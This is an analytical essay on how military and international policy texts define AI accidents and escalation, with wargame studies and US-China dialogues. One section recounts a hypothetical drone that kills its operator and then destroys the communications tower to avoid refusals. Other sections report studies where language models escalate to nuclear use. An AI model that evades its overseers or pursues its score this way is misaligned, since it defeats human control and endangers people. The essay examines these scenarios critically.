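Two other changes are relevant to accidents. The board wanted human beings to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems, but the adopted principle leaves out outcomes. The board also wanted systems that could detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption". Officials changed this to "unintended consequences", which can be harmless. The wording alone does not show why they made these changes.

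Neither version defines "unintended" or specifies whose intention matters, though a designer, an operator and a commander may want different things from the same system. The weapons directive is clearer on this because it names commanders and operators.

The principles mostly address model failure, where a system does something unexpected and someone has to detect this and switch it off. They also address institutional causes by requiring trained people, clear documentation and testing throughout a system's life. Department of Defense (2021), a May 2021 memorandum on implementing the principles, used the research field's own term, "AI safety".

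### The commission's account of escalation

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Robert Work was the commission's vice chair, and Jason Matheny was a member. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, dealt with the risks of AI accidents mainly in one chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

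The chapter begins by presenting AI as a way to prevent accidents. The commission argued that well-designed weapons could reduce "accidental engagements" and civilian deaths. It also wrote of "inadvertent engagements", most often caused by misidentifying a target, and of "unintended military engagements". It did not define these phrases or say whether their meanings differed. The first two, at least, include mistakes that people already made without AI.

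The commission was clearer about causes when it turned to escalation. It named three ways for a conflict to grow when nobody wanted it to:

- a system fails to perform as intended;
- AI-enabled weapons interact on the battlefield in complicated ways that nobody has tested;
- people or machines misread signals or actions.

It added that faster, more automated fighting would leave less time to calm things down.

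The first cause starts accidental escalation, and the second may too. The third can produce inadvertent escalation. RAND's strategists had separated these two kinds of escalation, but the commission used "unintended" or "inadvertent" for both. Of these texts, only the commission's named a path from a system failure to a wider conflict.

It also matched remedies to particular dangers, which Arnold and Toner did not do for escalation in the same year:

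| Danger | Remedy the commission recommended |
|---|---|
| AI authorises the use of nuclear weapons | A public statement that only humans can do so, with similar commitments from Russia and China |
| AI-enabled systems cause inadvertent escalation | Talks with Russia and China on crisis stability |
| Badly designed or misused weapons behave unpredictably | International standards of practice, developed with allies |
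| States cannot check that others are keeping an agreement | Research on technical means of verification |
| AI weapons spread without regulation | Research on ways to prevent their spread |

The commission treated organizational breakdown mainly as a foreign problem. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that the United States would field safe and reliable AI weapons. It saw little evidence that competitors had procedures as rigorous, and cited Russian unmanned ground vehicles that had performed poorly in Syria. It also warned that competition might push states to field untested systems.

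There are reasons to doubt this contrast. The commission acknowledged that any Russian or Chinese procedures were secret, so a lack of evidence proves little about how good they are. Two months before the commission reported, the US Air Force had called its own safety guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The commission did recommend improvements to testing methods elsewhere in its report. But Danzig had expected the American military to lose control of its own technology, and little of that worry appears in this chapter.

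The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* identified battlefield decisions as the area where the commission worried about rapid adoption of AI. The association noted that the commission otherwise opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it thought Russian or Chinese promises would probably be "empty ones". The commission also objected that states had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.

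### "Accidents" without a definition

In February 2023, the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague. The declaration is not legally binding. AGORA, a database of AI policies, dates the final text to 9 November in its entry for the declaration. Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration.

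The declaration uses the word "accidents" once, where it states that a principled approach to military AI should "minimize unintended bias and accidents". It then defines "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy", but it does not define "accidents" or give their causes.

None of the ten measures that follow mentions accidents, though one is entirely about bias. The closest is that states should reduce the risk of "failures", for instance by being able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. This closely follows the Pentagon's "governable" principle. Other measures include rigorous testing, oversight by senior officials, and training that helps people avoid automation bias.

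These measures would help against both model failure and organizational breakdown. The text never connects the word "accidents" to any measure, so it is only a guess that the word was meant to cover both.

None of the ten measures calls for states to warn each other when something goes wrong. The endorsing states agree to keep talking among themselves and to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. A government could comply fully without explaining to its neighbours why one of its drones had crossed the border.

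The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* quotes an American fact sheet which states that AI gives decision-makers better information faster, and that this "could help avoid unintended escalation". The fact sheet doesn't mention the risk the commission had warned about, that AI would speed up fighting and leave less time for restraint. Both could be right, because a commander may have a better picture of events but less time to think about it.

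### Two texts on AI in general

Governments also addressed unintended harm in texts that were not mainly about weapons. At a British summit on 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration warned of intentional misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want.

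This is close to Open Philanthropy's old division between misuse and accidents, with a new phrase for "accidents". The phrase describes model failure, and the declaration attributes the danger partly to capabilities that people do not fully understand and so find hard to predict. Its remedies include safety testing, shared research and more openness from companies.

In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden told American agencies to manage the risks from their own use of AI, including physical harm, bias, manipulation and poor performance. A system might perform poorly because it was inadequately trained, because people used it for something outside that training, or because an agency had fitted it badly into its staff's work. The last cause is close to what Hoffmann later called integration harm, and its inclusion means the memorandum deals more with organizations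 than the Bletchley text does.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Word used | Definition | Cause assumed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, safety standard, 2012 | Mishap | Unintentional death, injury, illness or damage | Left open | Redesign first, training last; an official accepts the remaining risk |
| Department of Defense, AI principles, 2020 | Unintended behavior, unintended consequences | None | Not stated | Testing, human judgement, ability to switch systems off |
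| NSCAI, 2021 | Accidental and inadvertent engagements, unintended escalation | None | Misidentified targets; system failure, untested interactions, misread signals | Testing, standards, talks with rivals, human control of nuclear weapons |
| Department of Defense, weapons directive, 2023 | Failure, unintended engagement | Defines both | Human error, software, enemy action, unexpected conditions | Testing, training, clear displays, senior review |
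| *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023 | Accidents, failures | None | Not stated | Testing, training, oversight, ability to switch systems off |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Unintended issues of control | None | Poorly understood capabilities | Safety testing, research, transparency |
| National security memorandum, 2024 | Physical harm, poor performance | Short descriptions | Bad training, unsuitable use, poor integration | Risk management by agencies, testing of advanced models |

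The two texts with firm definitions are the ones that people must apply to a particular weapon. An engineer filling in a hazard record has to know what belongs in it, and an official reviewing a weapon has to know what the weapon must not do. The states that endorsed the Political Declaration did not have to judge particular cases, so they could agree on "accidents" without defining the word.

### The drone that attacked its operator

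Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave an unusually clear example of model failure at a London conference in May 2023. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. The operator sometimes refused permission, which denied the drone points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then penalised it for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

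The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, included the story in its published summary, and news outlets around the world repeated it in early June. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, but still considered the outcome plausible.

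The drone in this story behaves much like the office-cleaning robot. No component breaks, but its score rewards destroying missile sites and leaves out the rule that it should not attack its own side, which the designers took for granted. In the second half of the story, the trainers' fix removes one bad behaviour but not the reason for it. The drone still loses points when it is refused permission, so it finds another way to prevent refusals.

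The official terms fit Hamilton's drone story awkwardly. A simulated death is not a mishap, because nobody is hurt. If a real drone had killed its operator, the death would have been both a mishap and an unintended engagement. The "governable" principle would also apply, but it assumes that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and the drone in Hamilton's story scored better by preventing that.

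The story is not evidence of how military AI behaves, because nobody ran the simulation. It does show that by 2023 a senior Air Force tester knew this kind of argument well enough to present it at a conference, and that reporters found it believable. The denial addressed only whether the event had happened. The directive's tests for unexpected behaviour should reveal whether a badly written score could lead to something similar.

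### The weapons policy and the 2026 strategy

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now also called itself the Department of War, issued a strategy for adopting AI much faster. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect "alignment", a term from the same research community as the 2016 definition of accidents.

GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* still lists the January 2023 edition of the weapons directive as the newest. This is weak evidence that the directive remains in force, since a catalogue can lag behind policy changes. If it remains in force, Hegseth's preference for speed would not require new wording, because the directive already allows unintended engagements at "acceptable levels" and officials can accept more risk without changing the definition.

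## How did a system failure become an account of unintended war?

Security scholars argued that a system failure could lead to war if other forces responded faster than people can think, a foreign government mistook the failure for a deliberate act, and leaders ran out of time to stop the escalation. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) made an early, detailed version of this argument. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Scharre, and it came out two months before the National Security Commission on AI published its shorter list of causes.

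Horowitz and Scharre's account also allows for an unintended war without a system failure. They wrote that AI systems could destabilise a crisis while working properly, and that an autonomous system could do something no commander wanted without malfunctioning.

There is no real war to test this account against, so most of the evidence comes from games. Machines and language models escalated in those games, sometimes very fast. The games provide much less evidence on whether a government would mistake another country's malfunction for an attack.

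### From the first error to the last chance to stop

An unintended war can start with an ordinary model failure. Such failures are especially likely in systems that watch for rare events such as nuclear attacks, because armed forces have very little data to train them on. Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, since military spending on AI was still fairly modest. They were more worried that a country would rush its testing because it expected its rivals to rush theirs.

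An autonomous system can also lead to unintended war without malfunctioning. Suppose a government tells its forces to defend its territorial claims without starting a war. When a foreign patrol boat blocks the way, a human captain can work out roughly what that guidance means, and can disregard it if it no longer makes sense. An autonomous boat follows its programming even when the rules no longer fit the situation or the commander's intent. Commanders cannot foresee every encounter, so in Horowitz and Scharre's view, anyone who sends such a boat into a crisis has limited their own choices in advance.

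This is close to what Arnold and Toner called a specification failure, though here the programmers may have written down exactly what the commander wanted at the time. In the terms of the Pentagon's weapons directive, the boat could cause an unintended engagement, but calling this a "failure" would be harder because the boat performed as designed.

Other forces then react. If they are also autonomous, the two sides' systems may trigger each other in ways that neither side has tested. Even simple programs can do this. Horowitz and Scharre cited sudden crashes in financial markets and a book about flies that was priced at $23,698,655.93 on Amazon because two sellers' pricing programs were responding to each other. Some Chinese scholars had written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human control, and some Americans called much the same thing "hyperwar". At that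 speed, the small errors common in every war, such as firing on one's own side, might spread before anyone could intervene.

If an autonomous ship fires on another country's patrol, that country's government has to decide whether the ship's government ordered the attack or the software did something unexpected. Governments already face this problem with human crews, who do not always follow orders. Autonomy adds the possibility that no person intended the act. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that the doubt remains even if the ship did exactly what its commander wanted, because the other side cannot see that. A ship can also raise tensions without firing, merely by crossing a border.

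Finally, leaders may decide to stop fighting and find that they can't. One reason to make a drone autonomous is to let it operate without a radio link, but without that link nobody can call it back. Horowitz and Scharre compared this to the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

The chain therefore combines two kinds of unintended escalation. An unexpected shot by a machine would start accidental escalation. A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous boat on patrol may start inadvertent escalation by misjudging how the other side will see it. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) revisited Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation to ask what AI might add to it.

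NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, had already published a fictional crisis that shows how systems could cause trouble while working correctly. In the scenario, China has connected its logistics, cyber, space and energy systems to a decision system called AMAS, which can raise their readiness without human approval. A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel in the South China Sea, and the Chinese vessel sinks with secret equipment aboard. Ten minutes later, an American carrier group enters the region. A system that connected the two events and raised readiness would be working as intended, but American commanders would see Chinese forces preparing for something.

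Each step from a system failure to a war can fail to lead to the next, and Horowitz and Scharre granted that in most cases people would still decide how to respond to an incident. They listed drone incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, none of which set off a wider war. Those cases are only partly reassuring, because people made the decisions in them, and the argument is about what happens when people no longer do. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that most of the new writing on AI and war focuses on risks and ethics more than on the bargaining advantages AI might bring. That literature therefore covers how a war might start more fully than how one might be avoided or ended.

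### Accidents as part of the job

Horowitz and Scharre argued that armed forces have every reason to want weapons that work but might still field a system that could fail like this, because they are used to accidents. People die in training even in peacetime. Forces may therefore tolerate some risk of accidents to gain a technological advantage, and when putting safety first would mean falling behind a rival, they "arguably place safety as a secondary consideration".

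The pressure is greatest just before and during a war, when a new weapon might save lives immediately. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that competition may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

This adds organizational breakdown to the chain, since the institution has chosen how much testing to do. But the evidence for it is thin. Horowitz and Scharre cited Danzig's *Technology Roulette* for the claim about safety and a report from the UN's disarmament research institute for the claim that accidents are routine, but they gave no accident figures. They also thought that military bureaucracies have strong reasons to ensure weapons are reliable before fielding them, and that existing procedures might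 cope with AI after some adaptation.

Another problem with treating accidents as routine is that their effects depend on where they happen. A crash on a training range mostly harms the force that caused it, and its commanders know it was a crash. If the same fault occurs near a foreign warship, another military has to interpret it. An accident rate that is tolerable at home may therefore be far too high in a disputed strait, and a military relying on habits formed in training would not notice the difference.

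### Rules for machines that meet at sea

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed a range of confidence-building measures as preliminary ideas for discussion and gave the drawbacks of each. Horowitz developed the concept further with the researcher Lauren Kahn.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Drawback they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about testing, and shared test standards | Countries skip tests to get ahead | Rivals' weapons may become more effective |
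| Talks between militaries | One side cannot explain what a system is doing | Talks are hardest when trust is lowest |
| Markings that show how autonomous a system is | Observers cannot tell whether a person is in control | Countries may lie, and observers may misunderstand honest markings |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Systems meet in disputed places | Staying out may seem to weaken a territorial claim |
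| Human control of every nuclear launch | A malfunction leads directly to nuclear use | A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft | Nobody is aboard to stop an error | Some countries may want such craft to secure their ability to retaliate |

A country that helps its rival prevent accidents through better testing also helps it build weapons that hit their targets. Horowitz and Scharre did not claim to know whether an enemy with reliable AI was worse than one with unreliable AI.

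Their most developed proposal was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Governments would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they encountered one another. The governments could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, consult through their militaries and set up a hotline for incidents in progress.

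The strongest argument for such an agreement is that other countries can verify compliance by watching what a drone does. If the rule is to keep a certain distance from foreign ships, they can see whether the drone keeps that distance. Arms control for autonomous weapons is otherwise very difficult, because an inspector cannot read a drone's code from outside.

Horowitz and Scharre found another precedent in maritime prize law, which developed from the 12th century to govern which ships a captain could attack and how to treat their crews and cargo. Captains far from home had to act on their own judgement, much as an autonomous vessel has to act on its programming. Prize law also shows how such rules can collapse. In the First World War, submarines that surfaced to follow them were exposed to attack, so navies abandoned the rules and turned to unrestricted submarine warfare.

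A country could also announce rules without waiting for an agreement. It might declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every country did the same, none of the ships would shoot first. This wouldn't help if a ship mistakenly detected an attack, much as a Patriot system detected a phantom missile in 2003.

Existing agreements are only modestly encouraging. The United States and China signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, but Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that incidents between the two countries had continued.

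The existing rules also assume that ships have crews. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that some rules require precautions such as a constant lookout, which an uncrewed vessel cannot post, while others cover only crewed craft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, drew up possible new rules. He and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, then had experts try them in a tabletop game.

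The game was set six years in the future, with an American carrier group supporting the Philippines against China in the South China Sea. Both the United States and China had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China refused them or agreed and then broke them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway, so adopting the rules would concede little. This is a sensible argument, but adopting the rules unilaterally would only stop one side from adding to the confusion.

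### What happened when machines played

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the earliest of these games. Players handled a future crisis in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would cause escalation at the same speed. RAND reported that these decisions led to inadvertent escalation in this game.

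The players showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, a signal that an opponent can misread. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, described the game's turning point in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring much. After the first human deaths in the game, she said, "it was a different game". If she is right, losing a drone may be less dangerous than the chain suggests, and most of the danger comes once people die. One game cannot establish that. RAND called its work exploratory and recommended trying other scenarios.

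Four years later, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran a wargame without human players. Language models ran eight invented countries, loosely based on real ones, with the same model playing all eight in any one simulation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

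Some simulations began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no crisis. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not tell them they were in a simulation.

All five models escalated in some way, most of them even when the game began peacefully. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. Rivera and colleagues saw countries in the game arm themselves against each other and, in rare cases, use nuclear weapons. The models' stated reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first.

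GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, was the most escalatory and unpredictable, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Such training makes a model follow instructions better and behave less harmfully. Rivera and colleagues warned that GPT-4-Base was not representative of the models companies deploy, and reported its results separately. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about deployed models, but it suggests that the way developers train a model affects how far it escalates.

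The study tests the danger that a government hands decisions to a model and the model makes aggressive ones. None of its simulations begins with an accident. The invasion and the cyberattack are deliberate, and nothing malfunctions. If the government had wanted restraint, the model's aggression would be a failure that led directly to escalation, without any foreign government misreading anything.

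A closer test compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A new American autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players must recommend a response. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the scenario's framing strongly affected their choices.

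### Accidents in Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, then built accidents into the rules of his own game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time.

The game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an officer acting without orders. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Its opponent saw the action and had to guess the intention, a step the earlier games had largely left out.

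The share of games in which each model crossed four nuclear thresholds was high:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column rests on very few cases. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent means one case and 14 per cent means two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950 on a scale that ends at 1,000) in one and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000.

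Accidents turned a limited nuclear crisis into total war, but only after the model had escalated most of the way, to 725 on the scale, where it was already using nuclear weapons. An accident of this kind is far more dangerous late in a crisis than early, and people who want to prevent one might do more good by keeping leaders away from the top of the scale than by perfecting the equipment.

The two cases don't show whether an opponent would have recognised an accident, because each happened on the final turn, when the opponent could no longer reply. Even Payne's paper sometimes misstates the cause. The main text explains that the accident rule produced both wars, but notes to some of the quotations describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out nuclear war.

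GPT-5.2 also escalated much further under time pressure, with a median peak of 900 in games with a deadline and 175 in games without one. However, the deadline was a date by which the models would lose, which is different from having only minutes to think. Payne also conceded that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

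Eight of the available actions were concessions or forms of surrender, and no model chose any of them in the 21 games. The most accommodating move the models made was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. If real advisers behaved like that, the last step in the chain would be a serious problem even with plenty of time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

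### What a game can't settle

A game's designer decides whether and how often accidents happen, so researchers cannot use these results to estimate how likely a war is. The format may also push players towards escalation. Rivera and colleagues cited earlier research in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. One explanation was that computer models give too little weight to the moral and other non-material consequences of war. Some of the escalation that appears to come from AI may therefore result from the use of computerised games.

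Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the wording of their prompts probably also affected the results, and that the results should not be taken as strong evidence of how such systems would behave in general. They thought governments were more likely to use models as advisers than to let them act alone. A person would then decide whether to follow the advice, but may come to approve it with very little thought, as the Patriot's operator did in Kuwait.

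RAND's Wong gave a better reason to play these games, citing the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. A game can reveal a route to war that planners had missed, but governments would still need evidence from exercises, equipment trials and real incidents to judge how much that route matters.

### Three definitions in a footnote

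In August 2023, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI had run with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The 23 named authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, CNAS and CSET. Their first footnote separates three dangers that many policy texts had run together, and cites a 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn:

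- *Accidents* occur when AI systems malfunction.
- *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when leaders or operators use AI inappropriately and make a situation more intense.
- *Unintentional conflict* occurs when uncertainty about how algorithms behave makes it harder for states to signal to each other, which may make war more likely although nobody wants it.

The definitions are useful because each problem they describe needs a different remedy. Testing can reduce malfunctions and training can reduce misuse, but neither lets a foreign government know what an autonomous ship is about to do.

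The definitions in Shoker and colleagues' footnote do not match the older meanings. Amodei and colleagues counted harmful behaviour as an accident even if nothing had malfunctioned, but the footnote's definition covers only malfunctions. Barry Posen's NATO commanders would have caused inadvertent escalation by using their forces normally, but the footnote's definition of that term covers only inappropriate use. The autonomous boat that follows outdated instructions is hard to place because it has not malfunctioned and its commander may have used it properly. It fits "unintentional conflict" best, but only if the other side is unsure what the boat will do.

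The footnote had little effect on how the workshop arranged its proposals. These included crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published descriptions of models and their limits, labels for AI-generated content, and joint exercises. Shoker and colleagues grouped them by kind of cooperation, such as communication or transparency, and not by which of the three dangers they would reduce. They noted that private companies could carry out many of the measures themselves, since they build most of the models.

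The case for informal measures also drew on Horowitz and Kahn. Governments can change or abandon such measures more easily than a treaty, and can start small and turn them into formal rules later. Shoker and colleagues thought this flexibility suited models whose abilities often become clear only after training. The flexibility is also a weakness, because a government can drop an informal measure in the middle of the crisis it was meant for.

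### Horowitz's second look

After working at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, Horowitz returned to the subject in the spring of 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He now gave the case against the chain from system failure to unintended war nearly as much space as the case for it. He wrote that there was no empirical evidence to decide between them because the use of AI in nuclear forces was still too new.

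One argument against this account is that a military would have little reason to fully automate its warning of a nuclear attack when it knows the software might be wrong. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. AI might also give leaders more time to decide whether a warning is real, by detecting a launch sooner. Horowitz and Scharre had mostly treated machine speed as reducing that time.

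Horowitz thought both sides could be right at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much and stop looking for its errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore correct warnings. With experience, their trust comes to match what the technology can do. He considered the first period the most dangerous for strategic stability. By that he meant a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first and war happens only if somebody chooses it.

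A country's confidence in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack also affects the risk. A government that is sure its submarines would survive has little reason to automate its response, but one that fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes might automate despite the danger. Horowitz plausibly suggested that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted, but he acknowledged that this was a prediction.

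He did not settle the dispute between Perrow's followers and their critics over whether luck or planning and training had prevented an accidental nuclear war. If it was luck, adding complicated software is inherently risky, but if it was planning and training, governments might be able to manage AI in the same way.

Horowitz still proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, but made more modest claims for it. In 2021 he and Scharre had referred to the "perceived success" of the 1972 agreement. He now wrote that the 1972 agreement had reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly", and that an agreement on autonomous systems would work best in peacetime. He also recognised that it is hard to convince another government that a software failure was an accident. Notifying that government could help, but it would still be unable to see how much autonomy the system had.

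## Why were accidents proposed as common ground for the United States and China?

Horowitz's agreement on autonomous systems needs two rivals willing to discuss accidents before one happens. People who wanted Washington and Beijing to do so argued that a country may gain from a better missile or a stolen chip design, but it gains nothing when a machine does something nobody ordered. In their view, governments that distrust each other can still talk about preventing such accidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union talked about dangerous encounters at sea.

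The argument is strongest for unintended escalation, because a war that neither government wants would harm both. It is weaker for model failure. If a Chinese targeting system misreads its inputs on a test range, the United States loses nothing, and some American officers might welcome the failure. Organizational breakdown is the hardest of the three to discuss, since a government would have to describe its own institutions' faults to a rival.

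### Imbrie and Kania's bargain

Imbrie and Kania made the case for accidents as common ground in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, which CSET published in December 2019. They feared that the United States, China and Russia would rush out unsafe or untested systems to get ahead of each other. One of their examples was Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead and navigate by itself. They imagined it getting lost and entering another state's waters in *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a CSET op-ed from early 2020.

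Their brief lists the main risks as "failures, accidents, or unexpected emergent behaviors" in AI systems. It does not explain how an accident differs from a failure, but all three describe what a machine does, so they fall under model failure. A few paragraphs later, the brief pairs "accident" with "strategic miscalculations" among great powers, which is closer to unintended escalation. The lost drone would involve both, because its navigation would fail and another navy would then react.

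In their op-ed, Imbrie and Kania proposed that the great powers start by agreeing on definitions. Unofficial delegations could then discuss reward hacking, robustness to shifts in context and ways for people to supervise AI systems. These topics come almost directly from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper, so Imbrie and Kania were in effect asking Chinese and Russian experts to discuss an American research agenda. If these discussions went well, officials could add AI to existing talks on cyber security and nuclear weapons, and the militaries might eventually compare how they test their systems.

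Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, highlighted another useful suggestion from the brief, that governments compare how they weigh false alarms against missed threats. A military that fears a surprise attack may set its warning systems to accept more false alarms. A rival that knew this could at least guess which way those systems were likely to err.

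Imbrie and Kania admitted, as Horowitz and Scharre later did, that helping a rival with safety could strengthen its weapons, and added that it might bring those weapons into service sooner. American advice on testing would bring a Chinese weapon into service sooner if the Chinese military would otherwise wait until it worked properly, but would mostly prevent accidents if the military would field it anyway. Imbrie and Kania's bargain therefore depends on how much each country cares about reliability, a question they put outside the scope of their paper.

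Imbrie and Kania cited a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, and offered to share them. A lock does not make a warhead more accurate, so sharing it gives a rival little military advantage. The same is true of a few AI safety measures, such as the failsafe mechanisms Imbrie and Kania mentioned. But work on robustness usually improves the whole system's performance, so sharing it could also make a rival's weapons more effective.

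Later analysts tried to sort topics by how much discussing them would give away. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judges that non-technical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and lessons from running a safety institute, are less likely to speed up Chinese AI. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, covers risks from "accidents or misuse" and warns that participants might spread dangerous know-how or reveal their own side's capabilities. By these tests, much of Imbrie and Kania's technical agenda is riskier to discuss. Talks on the safer subjects can still improve how institutions behave, but they will not help engineers diagnose technical failures such as a drone getting lost.

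### Fourteen rounds and two glossaries

The longest-running attempt to have this conversation is a Track II dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. It began in October 2019, two months before the CSET brief. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

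The delegates soon ran into the problem that Imbrie and Kania had put first, the lack of shared definitions. According to Brookings (2025), this limited how precisely each team could understand the other's views. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* announced a glossary that the participants would publish in stages. The first part came out in August 2024, almost five years after the talks began.

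American and Chinese experts wrote parallel glossaries of AI terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese one, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), opens with weapons and weapon systems. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defense and a member of the US team, described a shared glossary that gives both sides a common framework, but the documents are less unified than that. The two teams turned to the vocabulary of risk in Munich in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that they put forward 20 terms and that each team wrote its own definitions for nine.

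Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, defended this approach in China Daily. She said that comparing definitions showed where the two sides' ideas of risk diverged, and that understanding the reasons for the differences mattered as well as reaching agreement. That is reasonable for scholars, but officials who want to make commitments to each other need a single text, or at least a clear list of the differences.

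A more pessimistic essay on Tsinghua CISS's website argues that warnings about shared AI risks keep failing to produce cooperation because countries now compete over how to define the risk. If so, "accident" is not a neutral term, because its definition would put companies under scrutiny if it started with faulty software, and navies if it started with ships and aircraft in disputed waters.

### What the delegates meant by "accidental"

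Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, one of the dialogue's later papers, divides the possible causes of a military crisis involving AI into technical failures and government uses. Technical failures include errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and natural interference with a signal. Government uses include deliberate disruption or destruction and, unexpectedly, "accidental/unauthorized" disruption or destruction.

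In this scheme, "accidental" describes something a government's own people do, such as a military hacker knocking out the wrong network. A drone firing because of a bug counts as a technical failure, though Arnold and Toner would have called it an accident.

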